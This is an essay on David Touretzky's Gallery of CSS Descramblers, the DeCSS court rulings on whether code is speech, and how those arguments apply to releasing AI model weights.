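# Touretzky's Gallery of CSS Descramblers and whether AI model weights are speech

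## The DVD lawsuit and what the gallery showed

The Gallery of CSS Descramblers is a web page that David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, put up in March 2000. It presents an algorithm for unscrambling the films on DVDs in several dozen forms, including program code, a picture of the code, plain English, a T-shirt, a song and (from 2001) a haiku. In January 2000 a federal judge in New York had barred three people from posting the algorithm as a program. Touretzky thought the order was incoherent because anyone competent who has the algorithm in one of these forms can produce the others, and some of them are obviously speech.

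People now argue about AI models in similar terms. A trained model consists largely of numbers called weights, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. If the US government tried to stop a release because the model was dangerous, the developer could answer that publishing the numbers is speech. In the DVD case, an early example, a court had to decide how free-speech law treats a file that people can read and that also makes a machine do something.

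Programmers write source code in a language such as C. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, usually the binary instructions that a processor runs. In *Source vs. Object Code*, an essay that the defence submitted at the trial, Touretzky (2000) gives the example of an instruction to add 7 to one of a Pentium processor's registers, which is 0000010000000111 in binary and "ADD AL,7" in symbols. He thought the distinction between source and object code was a convenient fiction for laymen. Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how an AI model behaves. They are neither source code nor object code; a separate program reads them and does arithmetic with them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

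The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. People who ask whether code "is speech" often confuse two questions. The first is whether the First Amendment covers code, so that a court must test any restriction on it against free-speech law. The second is whether the restriction passes that test. Many restrictions do, so a publisher can win on the first question and still lose the case. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral rules, which the government justifies by something other than the message they affect. The government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the rule may burden no more speech than necessary. Courts apply strict scrutiny to rules aimed at content, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means available.

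### CSS and DeCSS

CSS, the Content Scramble System, is the encryption that film studios put on DVDs. Touretzky explained how it works in *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement* (2001), a sworn statement for a later case in California. A formula turns a five-byte key into a long stream of bits that look random, and the studio combines this stream with the film's data. The same key always produces the same stream, so a player that has the key can generate the stream again and subtract it to recover the film.

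The disc has to carry the key, or nobody could watch the film, so the designers of CSS encrypted the key in layers. A title key scrambles each film file. A disk key, unique to the disc, encrypts the title keys, and the disc holds the disk key encrypted under each of 409 master keys. Makers of licensed players keep a master key in a chip or hide it in their software. Any one master key is enough to recover the disk key, then the title keys, then the film. In 1999, the master key of a software player made by Xing leaked.

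DeCSS was originally a Windows program that used the Xing key to unscramble a disc and save an ordinary copy of the film on the user's computer. It appeared on the internet in October 1999. A second program, css-auth, decrypted DVDs on computers running Linux, the free operating system. People soon called any software that defeats CSS "DeCSS". Most of the gallery's exhibits derive from css-auth or from C code that someone posted anonymously, rather than from the Windows program.

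### The lawsuit and the January 2000 injunction

The studios sued under section 1201(a)(2) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. The section forbids anyone to offer, provide or "otherwise traffic in" a technology that circumvents an access control on a copyrighted work. The ban applies if circumvention is the technology's primary design or purpose, if the technology has only limited commercially significant use otherwise, or if the person offering it markets it for circumvention. Circumvention includes descrambling or decrypting a work without the copyright owner's authority, and the ban can apply even if nobody has copied a film.

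Eight studios, among them Universal, Disney and Twentieth Century Fox, filed the suit on 14 January 2000 against Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600* under the name Emmanuel Goldstein, and two other men, Shawn Reimerdes and Roman Kazan. The film industry had first written to internet providers, with some success. After a California judge refused a temporary order against DeCSS in a separate trade-secret suit by the licensor of CSS, people began copying the program to as many sites as they could.

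Judge Lewis Kaplan heard the studios' request for an injunction on 20 January. According to the *Hearing transcript, in MPAA v. Reimerdes, Corley and Kazan* (2000), the defence argued that Linux users needed DeCSS to play discs they had bought. Kaplan answered that this would not help the defendants even if true, because playing a disc without a licensed key is circumvention as the Act defines it. The defendants had also filed no evidence for the claim. He ruled for the studios the same afternoon.

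Kaplan's *Order Granting Prelim. Injunction against Defendants* (2000) barred the three men, pending trial, from posting DeCSS on any website or otherwise trafficking in it. It defined DeCSS as "any computer program, file or device" that can decrypt the contents of a CSS-protected DVD and permits copying them. Touretzky inferred that the judge had declined to ban discussion of the algorithm, and he said so at the trial. Neither the order nor the opinion that followed mentions an English description of the algorithm. Kaplan did, though, distinguish the executable code he was targeting from programmers' comments, the notes to human readers that a computer ignores. He called the comments protected and recorded that the studios had disclaimed any effort to stop them.

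Kaplan gave his full reasons on 2 February, in *Memorandum Order, in MPAA v. Reimerdes, Corley and Kazan* (2000). He found it "far from clear" that DeCSS was protected speech, but assumed for the purposes of the motion that even executable code is expressive enough to earn some protection. He then weighed that expression against the studios' copyrights and found it slight, writing that the code's predominant character was "no more expressive than an automobile ignition key". The defendants also objected that the injunction was a prior restraint, an order that stops expression before publication and that courts presume unconstitutional. Kaplan replied that the classic cases concerned newspapers and public affairs, and that the doctrine did not require him to leave something as mainly utilitarian as DeCSS online until the trial.

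Courts had already faced the coverage question in cases about US export restrictions on encryption software. In *Bernstein*, in 1999, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that encryption source code is protected expression and gave no opinion on object code. It withdrew the opinion later that year when it agreed to rehear the case. In *Junger*, an Ohio trial court had held in 1998 that encryption source code is functional rather than expressive, and so unprotected. Kaplan cited both cases in February 2000 as evidence that courts were divided. In April the Sixth Circuit reversed the Ohio ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is expressive, whatever else the code does. This settled the coverage question in that circuit, but the court did not hold the export rules unconstitutional.

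Touretzky's *Gallery of CSS Descramblers* (2000) opens with this dispute, but its account is not quite fair. It cites *Bernstein* as good law without mentioning the withdrawal. It also reports Kaplan as indicating that executable source code has no First Amendment protection against prior restraint. That describes the outcome fairly but omits that he assumed the code had some protection and found that protection outweighed. Touretzky still asks a good question. If the law may suppress code that a computer can compile and run, but not a textual description of the same algorithm, where does the line fall?

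### The exhibits

Touretzky had been on the Carnegie Mellon faculty since 1984. He taught artificial intelligence and computational neuroscience, which uses computers to understand how brains work, and he sat on the board of the foundation that ran NIPS, the annual conference of neural-network researchers now called NeurIPS. He had no interest in free films, and told a reporter that he had never watched a film on DVD. But he had kept a copy of css-auth on his university website since December 1999. The *David S. Touretzky Deposition, in MPAA v. 2600* (2000) records that he talked with a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that paid for the defence, about representing him if he became a defendant. In March he told the defence team about the gallery.

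The page begins with two versions of the descrambling algorithm in C. One is the anonymous code posted in October 1999 to a mailing list for developers of a Linux DVD player. The head of the DVD licensing body later included the same code in an unsealed court filing in California, which is unusual for a trade secret. The other version is Derek Fawcus's, from css-auth. Fawcus used fewer lookup tables and unrolled one of the loops, writing out its repeated steps one after another. By comparing the two, a programmer learns that both methods work, and perhaps which is faster. Touretzky said in the Southern District of New York's *Transcript of Trial* (2000) that people can get that message only by reading source code. He raised no legal question about these two versions because he believed that the injunction covered both.

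For the first puzzle, Touretzky saved the C code as image files, which a C compiler cannot read. A person can type out the code from the image, and character-recognition software can convert it to text. Touretzky asked whether the image is an illegal circumvention device, or whether it is protected speech because no computer can execute it.

For the next exhibit, Touretzky wrote the algorithm in a programming language he had invented. The language was as precise as C but used different notation, and it had no compiler, so nobody could run the algorithm in that form. He asked whether he would become liable for trafficking in a circumvention device if someone else wrote a compiler after he had published the text.

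The next exhibit describes the algorithm in plain English, with an introduction, a diagram of how DVDs work, and a nearly line-by-line rendering of the C code that includes a few informalities and editorial remarks. Touretzky wrote that a knowledgeable C programmer could easily turn it back into C, while a non-programmer or a machine could not. He asked whether that was why it was protected, and whether the DMCA could suppress it if language technology improved until a machine could translate the text into working code. A partial test came soon, in October 2000, when Omri Schwarz released scripts that translated C into a mechanical sort of English and back again. Touretzky added a sample to the gallery. Today's language models routinely turn ordinary English descriptions of algorithms into running programs, so if legal status depended on whether a machine could do the translation, the plain-English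 exhibit would by now have lost its protection with no change to its text.

A variant of the same essay puts the matching C statement in a blue box beneath each English sentence. The file will not compile, because English and formatting instructions surround the code. But copying the C out of the boxes takes less skill than translating the English, and Touretzky asked whether the law could suppress the document for that reason. He held that all the exhibits were equivalent, yet in his captions he noted how much skill somebody would need to turn each one into a working program. A reader who doubts that they are equivalent could start from those notes.

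He also included Frank Stevenson's analysis of the CSS cipher. Stevenson had found a flaw that lets a computer work out a title key in under a minute without a master key. The page has lecture notes on CSS from a Carnegie Mellon course next to the analysis, along with the question of whether a court should declare the notes illegal.

A company called CopyLeft made the T-shirt, with Fawcus's code printed on the back, and ended up in court over it. Touretzky bought one and asked whether the DMCA banned its sale and whether wearing it in public would amount to trafficking. The last of the early exhibits was a small banner by Andrea Gnesutta, who had won a prize with it in a contest for ways of distributing the code. Kaplan had mentioned a contest of this sort in his February opinion, as a sign that people were trying to put DeCSS beyond the reach of the courts. The banner looks like a bumper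 sticker, but the image file also contains the complete css-auth source code, which a few simple operations will extract. Anyone whose browser displays the picture has already downloaded the code.

Kaplan saw the gallery in roughly this form. When Touretzky testified for the defence on 25 July 2000, the court received in evidence a printout of the main page and full copies of the invented-language, plain-English and mixed English-and-C versions. Kaplan's final ruling, on 17 August, was in favour of the studios.

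The more playful entries came later, mostly from strangers who had read about the testimony. Joe Wecker, of a band called Don't Eat Pete, turned the plain-English description into a seven-and-a-half-minute song, which MP3.com later banned. Someone else recorded a dramatic reading of the C code. Jeff Schrepfer removed the spaces from the source code and turned each remaining character into a very short note, producing a MIDI file, which is a list of notes for an electronic instrument. Touretzky asked whether the injunction covered "artistic performances" like these. The MIDI file is the stranger case because a listener hears only notes, though anyone who knew the conversion rule could recover the characters from them.

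Keith Winstein and Marc Horowitz, members of a student computing group at MIT, wrote a descrambler in Perl that takes up only 526 bytes. It grew out of a seminar on DVD decryption that MIT held in January 2001. Unlike DeCSS, it requires the user to supply the title key. A second version, five bytes longer, ran fast enough to watch a film with. By the end of March, someone had shortened the program to 434 bytes. Phil Carmody then found ways to encode these tiny programs as prime numbers, so a person could publish one as a single long number instead of as code in a programming language. Touretzky posed no legal question next to the Perl programs in his gallery, which are working code and fall on the forbidden side of Kaplan's line as clearly as the C code does.

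Touretzky received the haiku on 12 February 2001 through a service that hid the sender's address. It has 456 five-seven-five stanzas, and according to Touretzky it is both a commentary on the affair and a complete and correct description of the algorithm. It too has no question attached. If a programmer can rebuild the software from the poem, any rule meant to keep the algorithm from the public would have to ban the poem as well.

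### The takedown demand

On 5 February 2001, a week before the haiku arrived, Touretzky and Carnegie Mellon were sent a letter by Hemanshu Nigam (2001), who directed internet enforcement at the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the film studios' trade body. Nigam cited the August ruling and demanded that the university remove DeCSS immediately. The only web address in the letter was for Touretzky's personal home page.

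Touretzky replied the next day in a letter, which Webster (2001) excerpted in *David Touretzky* for the news site Linux Today. He pointed out that Nigam had not specified any files, and that the gallery contained the code in several dozen forms. He asked whether the industry meant to "exert editorial control over scholarly publications by computer science faculty", and if so, which kinds it would permit. He enjoyed the demand, which he thought was probably a form letter sent by mistake.

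The MPAA promised to "respond appropriately at the proper time". Its anti-piracy lawyer, Mark Litvack, said more to the *New York Times* in *Movie Industry Frowns on Professor's Software Gallery* (Gallagher, 2001). He doubted that an academic purpose made any legal difference, because someone who posts a program for the world cannot control how people use it. But the T-shirt and the song did not necessarily trouble him. A T-shirt, he said, is "not a device that, by itself, does anything". Asked where the line fell among the other exhibits, he said the industry and the courts would look at it. Touretzky told Gallagher that he would probably not post the newer software that let anybody copy a DVD with no technical knowledge, partly because he was "really interested in not getting sued".

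The gallery stayed online after the demand. In September 2001 it was the second of 77,800 Google results for "DeCSS", and in November Touretzky cited it to the California court as one of many places where anyone could still find the code. A Dutch mirror site still hosts a copy of the page from 5 March 2001.

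## Whether code can be separated from other expression, and how the courts answered

Touretzky argues by example in the gallery, but he had put the argument as propositions on 13 July 2000, when a lawyer for the studios questioned him by telephone twelve days before he testified. The *David S. Touretzky Deposition, in MPAA v. 2600* records his claims that code in a high-level language such as C has expressive content, that nobody can distinguish computer code from other forms of expression such as plain English, and that nobody can distinguish what people call source code from what they call object code.

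Together the claims form a single argument. If the law protects an English description of an algorithm, it must protect the same algorithm in C, and if it protects the C version, it must protect the binary program. The argument also needs a premise that Touretzky took for granted, that the law must treat two texts alike if they carry the same information. Kaplan came to accept most of the rest of the argument but rejected this premise.

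### Source code, object code and a small program

To show that C code is expressive, Touretzky relied mainly on the gallery's two C versions of the descrambler. At the deposition he added that an abstract description of the algorithm would have hidden the differences between the two versions, because those differences are in the implementation. He also testified that he and his colleagues mix English, equations, working code and code in made-up languages, sometimes on a single page of a paper.

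Binary code is a harder case, because most people assume that nobody reads it. Touretzky deliberately kept it off his website and did not link to the Windows DeCSS file, because he wanted to make a short, simple argument for C without also having to argue about the status of binaries. He discussed binaries in the essay he wrote for the court.

Touretzky argues there that "source" and "object" are relative terms. Source code is the input to a translating program and object code is its output, which is often the input to another translator. Early C++ compilers produced C, so C was their object code. A C compiler typically produces assembly language, a symbolic notation for the processor's instructions, which an assembler then turns into binary. Assembly language is therefore object code for the compiler and source code for the assembler. Even the binary may be translated again. The Crusoe processor,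 new at the time, translated Pentium instructions into another machine language before carrying them out.

He found the word "executable" just as hard to define. Source code can run without being compiled if a program called an interpreter runs it directly, and most laser printers contained an interpreter for PostScript, a page-description language that people can read. The DeCSS file was binary, but it would not run on a Sun workstation unless someone first wrote software to imitate a Pentium and parts of Windows.

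Touretzky's worked example is a C program that multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to 5 and prints the result, 5 factorial. The program counts up from 1, multiplying as long as the counter passes the test "i<6". He compiled it for a Sun workstation and followed the test through each stage. In assembly language it becomes "cmp %o0, 5", an instruction to compare the number in one of the processor's registers with 5. In the binary file it is 80a22005, written in hexadecimal, a compact notation for binary digits. The last digit is the 5 from the comparison. A program called a disassembler converts the binary back into assembly language.

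The 6 became a 5 because of how the compiler builds loops. The next assembly instruction continues the multiplication if the counter is less than or equal to 5, which for whole numbers is the same as less than 6. A reader cannot see this from the C code. Touretzky concluded that compiling brings out some ideas, such as how best to carry out a task on a particular processor, but usually discards others, such as the programmer's comments. In his listings, compiling also discards the variable names "i" and "result". The assembly version identifies the two variables only by their positions in memory, so a reader has to work out what each is for.

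The example shows that people can read binary code, but not that they often do or that they could read a large program this way. It has only thirty instructions, and the essay prints the C version alongside. The history of DeCSS is better evidence. Touretzky pointed out that someone had apparently broken CSS by disassembling a software DVD player, understanding what it did, and rewriting the descrambling routine in C. He concluded that the forms differ "in degree only". That seems right, and the essay gives a court good reason to distrust the labels "source" and "object". But the law often draws lines between things that differ in degree, so a court could still treat the two ends of the scale differently.

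### Converting one form into another

According to the Southern District of New York trial transcript, Touretzky said the gallery's exhibits were "all interconvertible". The defence lawyer asked how much skill the conversion would take, and Touretzky answered that anyone who had taken an undergraduate course in C should be able to do it.

The next witness, the Princeton computer scientist Andrew Appel, gave an example from outside the gallery. When Bruce Schneier designed the Blowfish algorithm, people were still unsure whether US law allowed them to post encryption algorithms on the internet. A programmer (in Finland, as Appel recalled) wrote a tool that translated Schneier's C code into English and then back into C. Appel thought the tool showed how hard it is to ban source code while permitting English descriptions of the same algorithm.

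Touretzky's own testimony qualifies this claim. He said at the deposition that his line-by-line English version lost nothing, but that other English descriptions are too vague to count as implementations. At the trial he conceded that the software in Frank Stevenson's analysis of CSS would not immediately decrypt a DVD, although a knowledgeable person could use the material to do so. So one form can be converted into another if the description is precise and the reader has some training.

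The second condition has weakened because language models can now do the translating. A reader of the plain-English exhibit no longer needs the undergraduate course. Touretzky's claim is therefore truer than when he made it, but a judge can draw more than one conclusion from it.

### Two questions from the judge, and a padlock

While Touretzky was explaining the image of the C code, Kaplan interrupted to ask whether this meant that the preliminary injunction, if legally correct, was "far too narrow". Touretzky agreed. He said that to keep people from decrypting DVDs, the court would have to stop every description from which someone could build a decrypter, including a conversation with a programmer who had a good memory.

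Touretzky clearly thought the ban should be lifted. But a judge who believed the studios were entitled to effective protection could start from the same equivalence and ban more. The gallery cannot show which of them is right, because that depends on how valuable the speech is and how much harm it does.

Touretzky had complained that he could publish the formula for LSD or the plans for a bomb's timer, though he could not legally possess the drug or the bomb, while the injunction outlawed some uses of the language he worked in. Kaplan also asked him whether computer scientists sometimes build hardware, and whether it might help one of them to build a device that someone else had patented. Touretzky said yes to both, and Kaplan did not pursue the point. Presumably he meant that patent law can forbid a scientist to build a device, however instructive it would be, so usefulness to science cannot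 exempt code from the law either.

Touretzky had already given a partial answer at the deposition, when the studios' lawyer asked about devices that descramble cable television. He said that a device consisting only of software is speech, which the government may not prohibit. In his view, the government may ban a physical descrambler that has no lawful use, but not the plans for building one. This reasoning treats DeCSS like the plans, which is a problem because DeCSS, unlike the plans, descrambles as soon as someone runs it.

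Touretzky also allowed an exception when the lawyer asked about software that could defeat the encryption on a nuclear warhead's trigger. He thought that its source code deserved protection in principle, but that the government might be allowed to limit its distribution if the risk to national security was immediate and grave. The question then was how bad the consequences of publishing code have to be before the government may step in.

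Law professor Orin Kerr criticized the *Junger* ruling of April 2000, which had protected source code as an expressive means of exchanging ideas about programming. Kerr wrote that everything is an expressive means of exchanging information about itself. In his examples, the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand it over and let the other person take it apart, and the most instructive way to teach bank robbery is to rob a bank. He argued that if this kind of expression were enough, the First Amendment would cover all conduct. Rozenshtein (2024) quotes the passage at length in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* and agrees with Kerr. Rozenshtein would treat code as speech only where its expressive function outweighs its functional role.

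The objection has some force against Touretzky's evidence. A programmer can learn from comparing the two C versions that there is more than one way to write the algorithm, but a locksmith can also learn something from comparing two padlocks. Judge Newman answered Kerr in a footnote to the appeal decision in the DVD case, *Universal City Studios Inc. v. Corley* (2001). He wrote that a padlock and a program can both convey information, but only the program does so in a system of notation that people can understand. This is a good answer for C, which programmers use to write to one another. Whether it also works for binary code depends on how seriously one takes the factorial example's point that people can read binary code too.

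### The August 2000 ruling

The studios' lawyer asked Touretzky no questions at the trial, and Kaplan told him that his testimony was "illuminating and important". Much of it reappears in Kaplan's final opinion in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (S.D.N.Y.). In February Kaplan had doubted whether DeCSS was protected speech. In August he wrote that nobody could seriously argue that the government may regulate any form of code without reference to the First Amendment. He described idea, human language, source code and object code as a continuum, in which fewer people can read each successive form but each expresses the same idea. He therefore held that the First Amendment covers both source code and object code. In a footnote, he thanked Touretzky for his "lucid explication" of the continuum but warned that the court would not reach the same conclusion as Touretzky.

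Kaplan then distinguished a program's expressive aspect, which is what it conveys to a person who reads it, from its functional aspect, which is what it makes a computer do. He compared the DMCA's ban to laws against possessing burglar's tools. Legislatures pass those laws to prevent burglaries, regardless of whether someone is expressing himself by collecting attractive tools. Congress likewise wanted to stop people from getting round access controls, regardless of what programmers might learn from the code. Kaplan therefore classed the ban as content-neutral. He rejected as too simple the defendants' argument that it was aimed at content because it suppressed a particular kind of expression. He added that, because of what these programs do, he would apply the same level of scrutiny even if the defendants were right.

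The version of intermediate scrutiny that he used comes from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a man who had burned his draft card in protest. Burning a card is an act that also sends a message. The Supreme Court held that the government may restrict such an act, and incidentally the message, if the restriction meets certain conditions. Kaplan went through them in order:

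- The rule must further an important or substantial government interest. Kaplan found one in protecting digital works from piracy. The Constitution itself empowers Congress to protect copyright, and trade in copyrighted works matters to the economy.
- The interest must be unrelated to suppressing free expression. Kaplan held that it was, since protecting copyright does not involve suppressing particular views.
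- The incidental restriction on speech must be no greater than is essential to the interest. Later cases had relaxed this condition, so that the government need not choose the least restrictive means. It is enough that the government would achieve its aim less effectively without the rule.

On the last condition, Kaplan acknowledged that the ban also covers tools for accessing uncopyrighted material and for making lawful use of copyrighted material, but he held that it was still no broader than necessary. This is the least developed step in his analysis. He gave it a single sentence, with a footnote saying that technology might one day block only the infringing uses.

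Kaplan spent longer on an objection from Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who had argued that "functionality" is a stand-in for harm and that code does no harm until someone chooses to run it. Kaplan agreed that functionality was a stand-in for harm, but he thought that publishing a decryption program was closely enough connected to its misuse, because such programs spread so fast online.

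None of this settles whether the law could ban Touretzky's plain-English exhibit. Kaplan comes close to the question in two footnotes to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. In one, he praises Touretzky's "commendable candor" in admitting that, on Touretzky's logic, the injunction was either too broad or too narrow. He explains that it covered only code because the studios had asked for nothing more, so the distinction Touretzky had spent months attacking came from their request rather than from a legal theory. Kaplan does not say whether he would have granted a wider injunction. In the other footnote, he dismisses as an overstatement the defendants' claim that the DMCA would ban such programs in any form, including English, but he does not say where the ban would stop.

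His reasoning suggests that a court concerned with function can accept that all the exhibits express the same idea and still distinguish them by how much work a reader has to do to unscramble a film. He wrote that DeCSS lets anyone with "a modicum of computer skills" get round the studios' access controls. In 2000, the plain-English exhibit did not let someone with so little skill do that.

### The appeal

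Corley appealed, and the Second Circuit upheld the injunction on 28 November 2001. Newman first explained why code can be speech. He wrote that the First Amendment would protect a novel written in strings of 1s and 0s just as it protects one in English, and that the novel would be no more obscure to most readers than a work in Sanskrit. Programs consist mostly of instructions, but so do recipes, and a recipe is still speech even though following it requires an oven. Instructions count as speech when they convey information to a human being.

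Newman distinguished the audiences that a programmer may address through code. Communication with the computer is never protected, and communication with the program's user may not be either. In an earlier case, *Vartuli*, the court had refused protection to software that gave currency traders instructions to buy and sell, because the sellers had marketed it for customers to follow mechanically. But Newman held that code is speech when a programmer uses it to communicate with another programmer, which is the use Touretzky had claimed for his C exhibits.

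The defendants argued that the law should therefore treat code exactly like a blueprint or a recipe. A group of computer scientists supporting them wrote that code is "as passive as a cake recipe". Newman had just compared code to a recipe himself to show that it is speech, but he would not take the comparison further. A recipe produces nothing until a person understands it, decides to follow it and does the work, whereas code can make a computer do the work at once, and a click may be the only human action needed. Newman accepted that somebody still has to run the program, but he held that this "momentary intercession of human action" does not turn code into pure speech. He quoted Kaplan's reply to Tien at length in support.

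This is a stronger answer to the gallery than the burglar's tools argument because it identifies what a human reader contributes. People have to understand the plain-English exhibit to follow it, but they can run DeCSS with a click, without understanding it. The contrast is strongest for the finished Windows program. C source code falls in between because a user normally has to compile it first, but Newman did not treat source code and the finished program differently.

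He then compared DeCSS to a skeleton key, except that DeCSS also communicates. A ban on keys that open jail cells would be content-neutral, he wrote, even if some of the keys had slogans on them. He applied much the same test as Kaplan, in a later wording that forbids a rule to burden "substantially more" speech than necessary. He readily found a substantial interest, unrelated to expression, in preventing unauthorised access to encrypted films. The burden on speech took more argument. The government could have punished only the people who decrypted films illegally, but a content-neutral rule does not have to be the least restrictive one available. The result also rests partly on the defendants' failure to propose a way to prevent instant worldwide distribution of the program that would restrict its speech component less.

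In another footnote, Newman discussed the machine translation of English into code. Citing Appel, he wrote that such programs already existed, though they were apparently still rudimentary, and he predicted that computers would increasingly be able to execute instructions written for people. Appel had described only a tool that could turn its own English output back into C. Newman took the trend as another reason to treat programs as speech, since prose instructions for writing a program are clearly protected.

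He did not consider how the same trend would affect his contrast between code and recipes. Someone who pastes the plain-English exhibit into an AI model and gets back a working descrambler need not understand the text any better than someone who clicks on DeCSS understands its code. By Newman's reasoning, the English would then also have a functional aspect. A court could still call it speech but uphold a ban on it because of what it does, which is the wider injunction Kaplan had asked Touretzky about.

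## Whether model weights express anything

Touretzky's argument depends on people being able to convert one form of the algorithm into another. Part of this argument applies easily to model weights, which developers usually release as a file of binary numbers. Anyone can change the file format, save the numbers as an image, print them or read them aloud, and a patient listener could type them back in and run the same model. A law that banned the file but allowed the printout would raise the same problem as Touretzky's picture of the C code.

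The plain-English exhibit has no real counterpart among model weights, though. A programmer can write a working descrambler from it. A paper about a language model may describe the model's structure and how the developers trained it. A programmer can write software from that too, but the software does nothing useful until it has weights, and getting them takes a large body of text and a great deal of computation. Even then the numbers will normally come out different, because training starts from random values. The programmer may get a model that behaves similarly, but could recover the original weights only from a description that lists them.

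By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 8.4 × 10²² operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take more than six years, and a thousand such chips would take about two and a half days. At two dollars an hour per chip, the rental would cost roughly $117,000, not including the cost of collecting the text. For a model with a hundred times as many weights and ten times as much text, the rental would cost a thousand times as much.

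The law can distinguish a description of a model from its weights in a way it couldn't with DeCSS, where a programmer could turn the permitted English description into the forbidden program. A ban on publishing weights could leave papers, lectures and training software alone and still keep most people from running the model. The small steps from English to binary code in Touretzky's argument also have no equivalent here, because nobody can get from a paper to the weights that way.

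One reply is that people can copy a model without its weights. In distillation, someone collects a model's answers and trains another model, usually a smaller one, to imitate them. But this requires access to a working model, so outsiders have nothing to distil if the developer has released neither the weights nor a service that runs them. Cheaper training is the more serious objection, because it would eventually let a paper's readers build an equally capable model for very little money. The distinction between paper and weights would then weaken, much as the one between English and C did once language models could translate one into the other. It would last longest for the newest and largest models, which governments are most likely to want to restrict.

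### Size and legibility

A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. A printout would use four hexadecimal characters per weight, or 28 billion in total. At 3,000 characters a page, that is about 9.3 million pages, which would make a stack more than 900 metres high if printed single-sided on ordinary paper. Reading out one weight every second would take about 220 years. By comparison, the first Perl descrambler from MIT is 526 bytes long and fills less than a fifth of a page.

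A very small model is easy to read. Take a single artificial neuron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a third number, the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Let both weights be 1 and the bias −1.5. The total is then 0.5 if both inputs are 1, −0.5 if only one is, and −1.5 if neither is. The neuron outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes logical AND. A reader can also see that changing the bias to −0.5 would turn it into OR.

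So weights are not inherently unreadable. Their legibility depends partly on size, as it does for binary code, and Touretzky's factorial program was only thirty instructions long. It also depends on organization. Programmers divide a large program into named parts so that other people can follow it, but training doesn't arrange weights for anyone's convenience, and in a large model a single weight usually has no meaning of its own that anyone can state.

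Rozenshtein illustrated the difference by printing a toy model's Python source code next to a list of its weights. He wrote that anyone who knew a little Python could understand the code, while even a skilled engineer could not find "meaning" in the numbers. The example was unfair because the weights were random starting values from before any training, so they had no meaning to find. He added that trained weights would be no clearer, which is right for models of realistic size if the reader has only the printout.

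Interpretability researchers try to do better by using software to analyse a model's insides. In a later essay with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, Rozenshtein observed that leading experts had needed months and a lot of computation just to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, quotes the passage to dispute its legal importance.

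The experts in Rozenshtein's example had only begun to explain their model after months of work. On that evidence, "investigate" describes what experts can do with a large model's weights more accurately than "read" does. A defender of weights as speech could point out that Touretzky also needed a tool, the disassembler, to read his binary program, but a disassembler can account for every instruction in a program like his.

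### Whether people use weights to communicate

Rozenshtein's argument is mainly about how people use source code and weights, and legibility is only part of his evidence. He argues that programmers show each other source code to explain ideas, whereas people distribute weights so that computers can run them. He concludes that the First Amendment does not generally cover distributing weights.

He calls the weights machine-readable instructions, which writers on both sides of the debate would dispute. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, told the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency that weights are not code and are more like a very complex database. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, agree that models are not made of code, although they oppose free-speech protection for them. The label is less important than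 it may seem, because the numbers determine what the machine does whether one calls them instructions or data. When the bias of the single neuron changes from −1.5 to −0.5, the machine computes OR instead of AND, although the program that does the arithmetic stays the same.

Rozenshtein considers the objection that weights are scientific data. The raw output of a seismograph is just as unreadable, and the law may well protect its publication. He answers that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe some underlying reality. This is true of most downloads, but less true of researchers who publish weights so that others can examine them or check a result. For those researchers, the comparison with data is a good one.

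He also allows that a limit on distributing weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using the model at all, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game even if the game's object code is not speech. He thinks this will rarely matter, because most people use models that run on a company's computers and never need the weights. But people would need them to use a model that exists only as a download, or to modify one in ways that no company offers.

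The other exception is for someone who distributes weights to make a point, such as opposition to AI regulation. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would then apply, but thinks the government could still win under the intermediate scrutiny that courts use for draft-card burning. Alec Muffett, a security engineer, replied to Rozenshtein with a blog post consisting of the word "poppycock" and a joking prediction that people would print model weights on T-shirts by 2026. A T-shirt with 3,000 characters on it would hold 750 weights, so the single neuron would fit easily, but the 7-billion-weight model would need 9.3 million shirts. Wearing one of them would be a protest, which Rozenshtein already counts as expression. CopyLeft's shirt was a harder case because it carried the whole working algorithm.

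### Whether a model is a form of the text it learned from

Paradis bases his argument on the training text rather than on a description of the model. He limits it to large language models, which learn from text, and would treat a model of protein folding or the game of Go like any other scientific data. The text that goes into a language model is speech, he argues, and choosing and weighting it takes editorial judgment, which the Supreme Court treated as expressive in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social-media companies select and rank posts. Speech also keeps its protection when it is encoded, whether as marks on a CD or as pulses in a fibre-optic cable. Paradis infers that a language model's weights are "pure speech", so a law aimed at creating or distributing them must survive strict scrutiny. He considers the programs that run the model to be instructions, and would let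 the government regulate those under the easier test.

The claim about encoding is the weak one. A CD player recovers a recording somebody made, but nobody can recover the training text from a model's weights, apart from passages the model has memorised. Most of what the model produces is text nobody wrote. By the gallery's standard, two things carry the same expression if people can convert each into the other, and here the conversion works in only one direction. Paradis concedes that a model abstracts from its sources far more than a compressed file does, and does not convey discrete ideas as a sentence does. He replies that neither fact is decisive under existing law, since courts also protect music and nonsense.

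His example of two models, one trained only on Fox News transcripts and the other only on MSNBC transcripts, is a better argument. The models would give starkly different answers, so a developer can convey a point of view by choosing the training text. This is a good reason to cover a model built to express an outlook. It is less persuasive for a general-purpose model, whose developer wants it to be able to argue any side.

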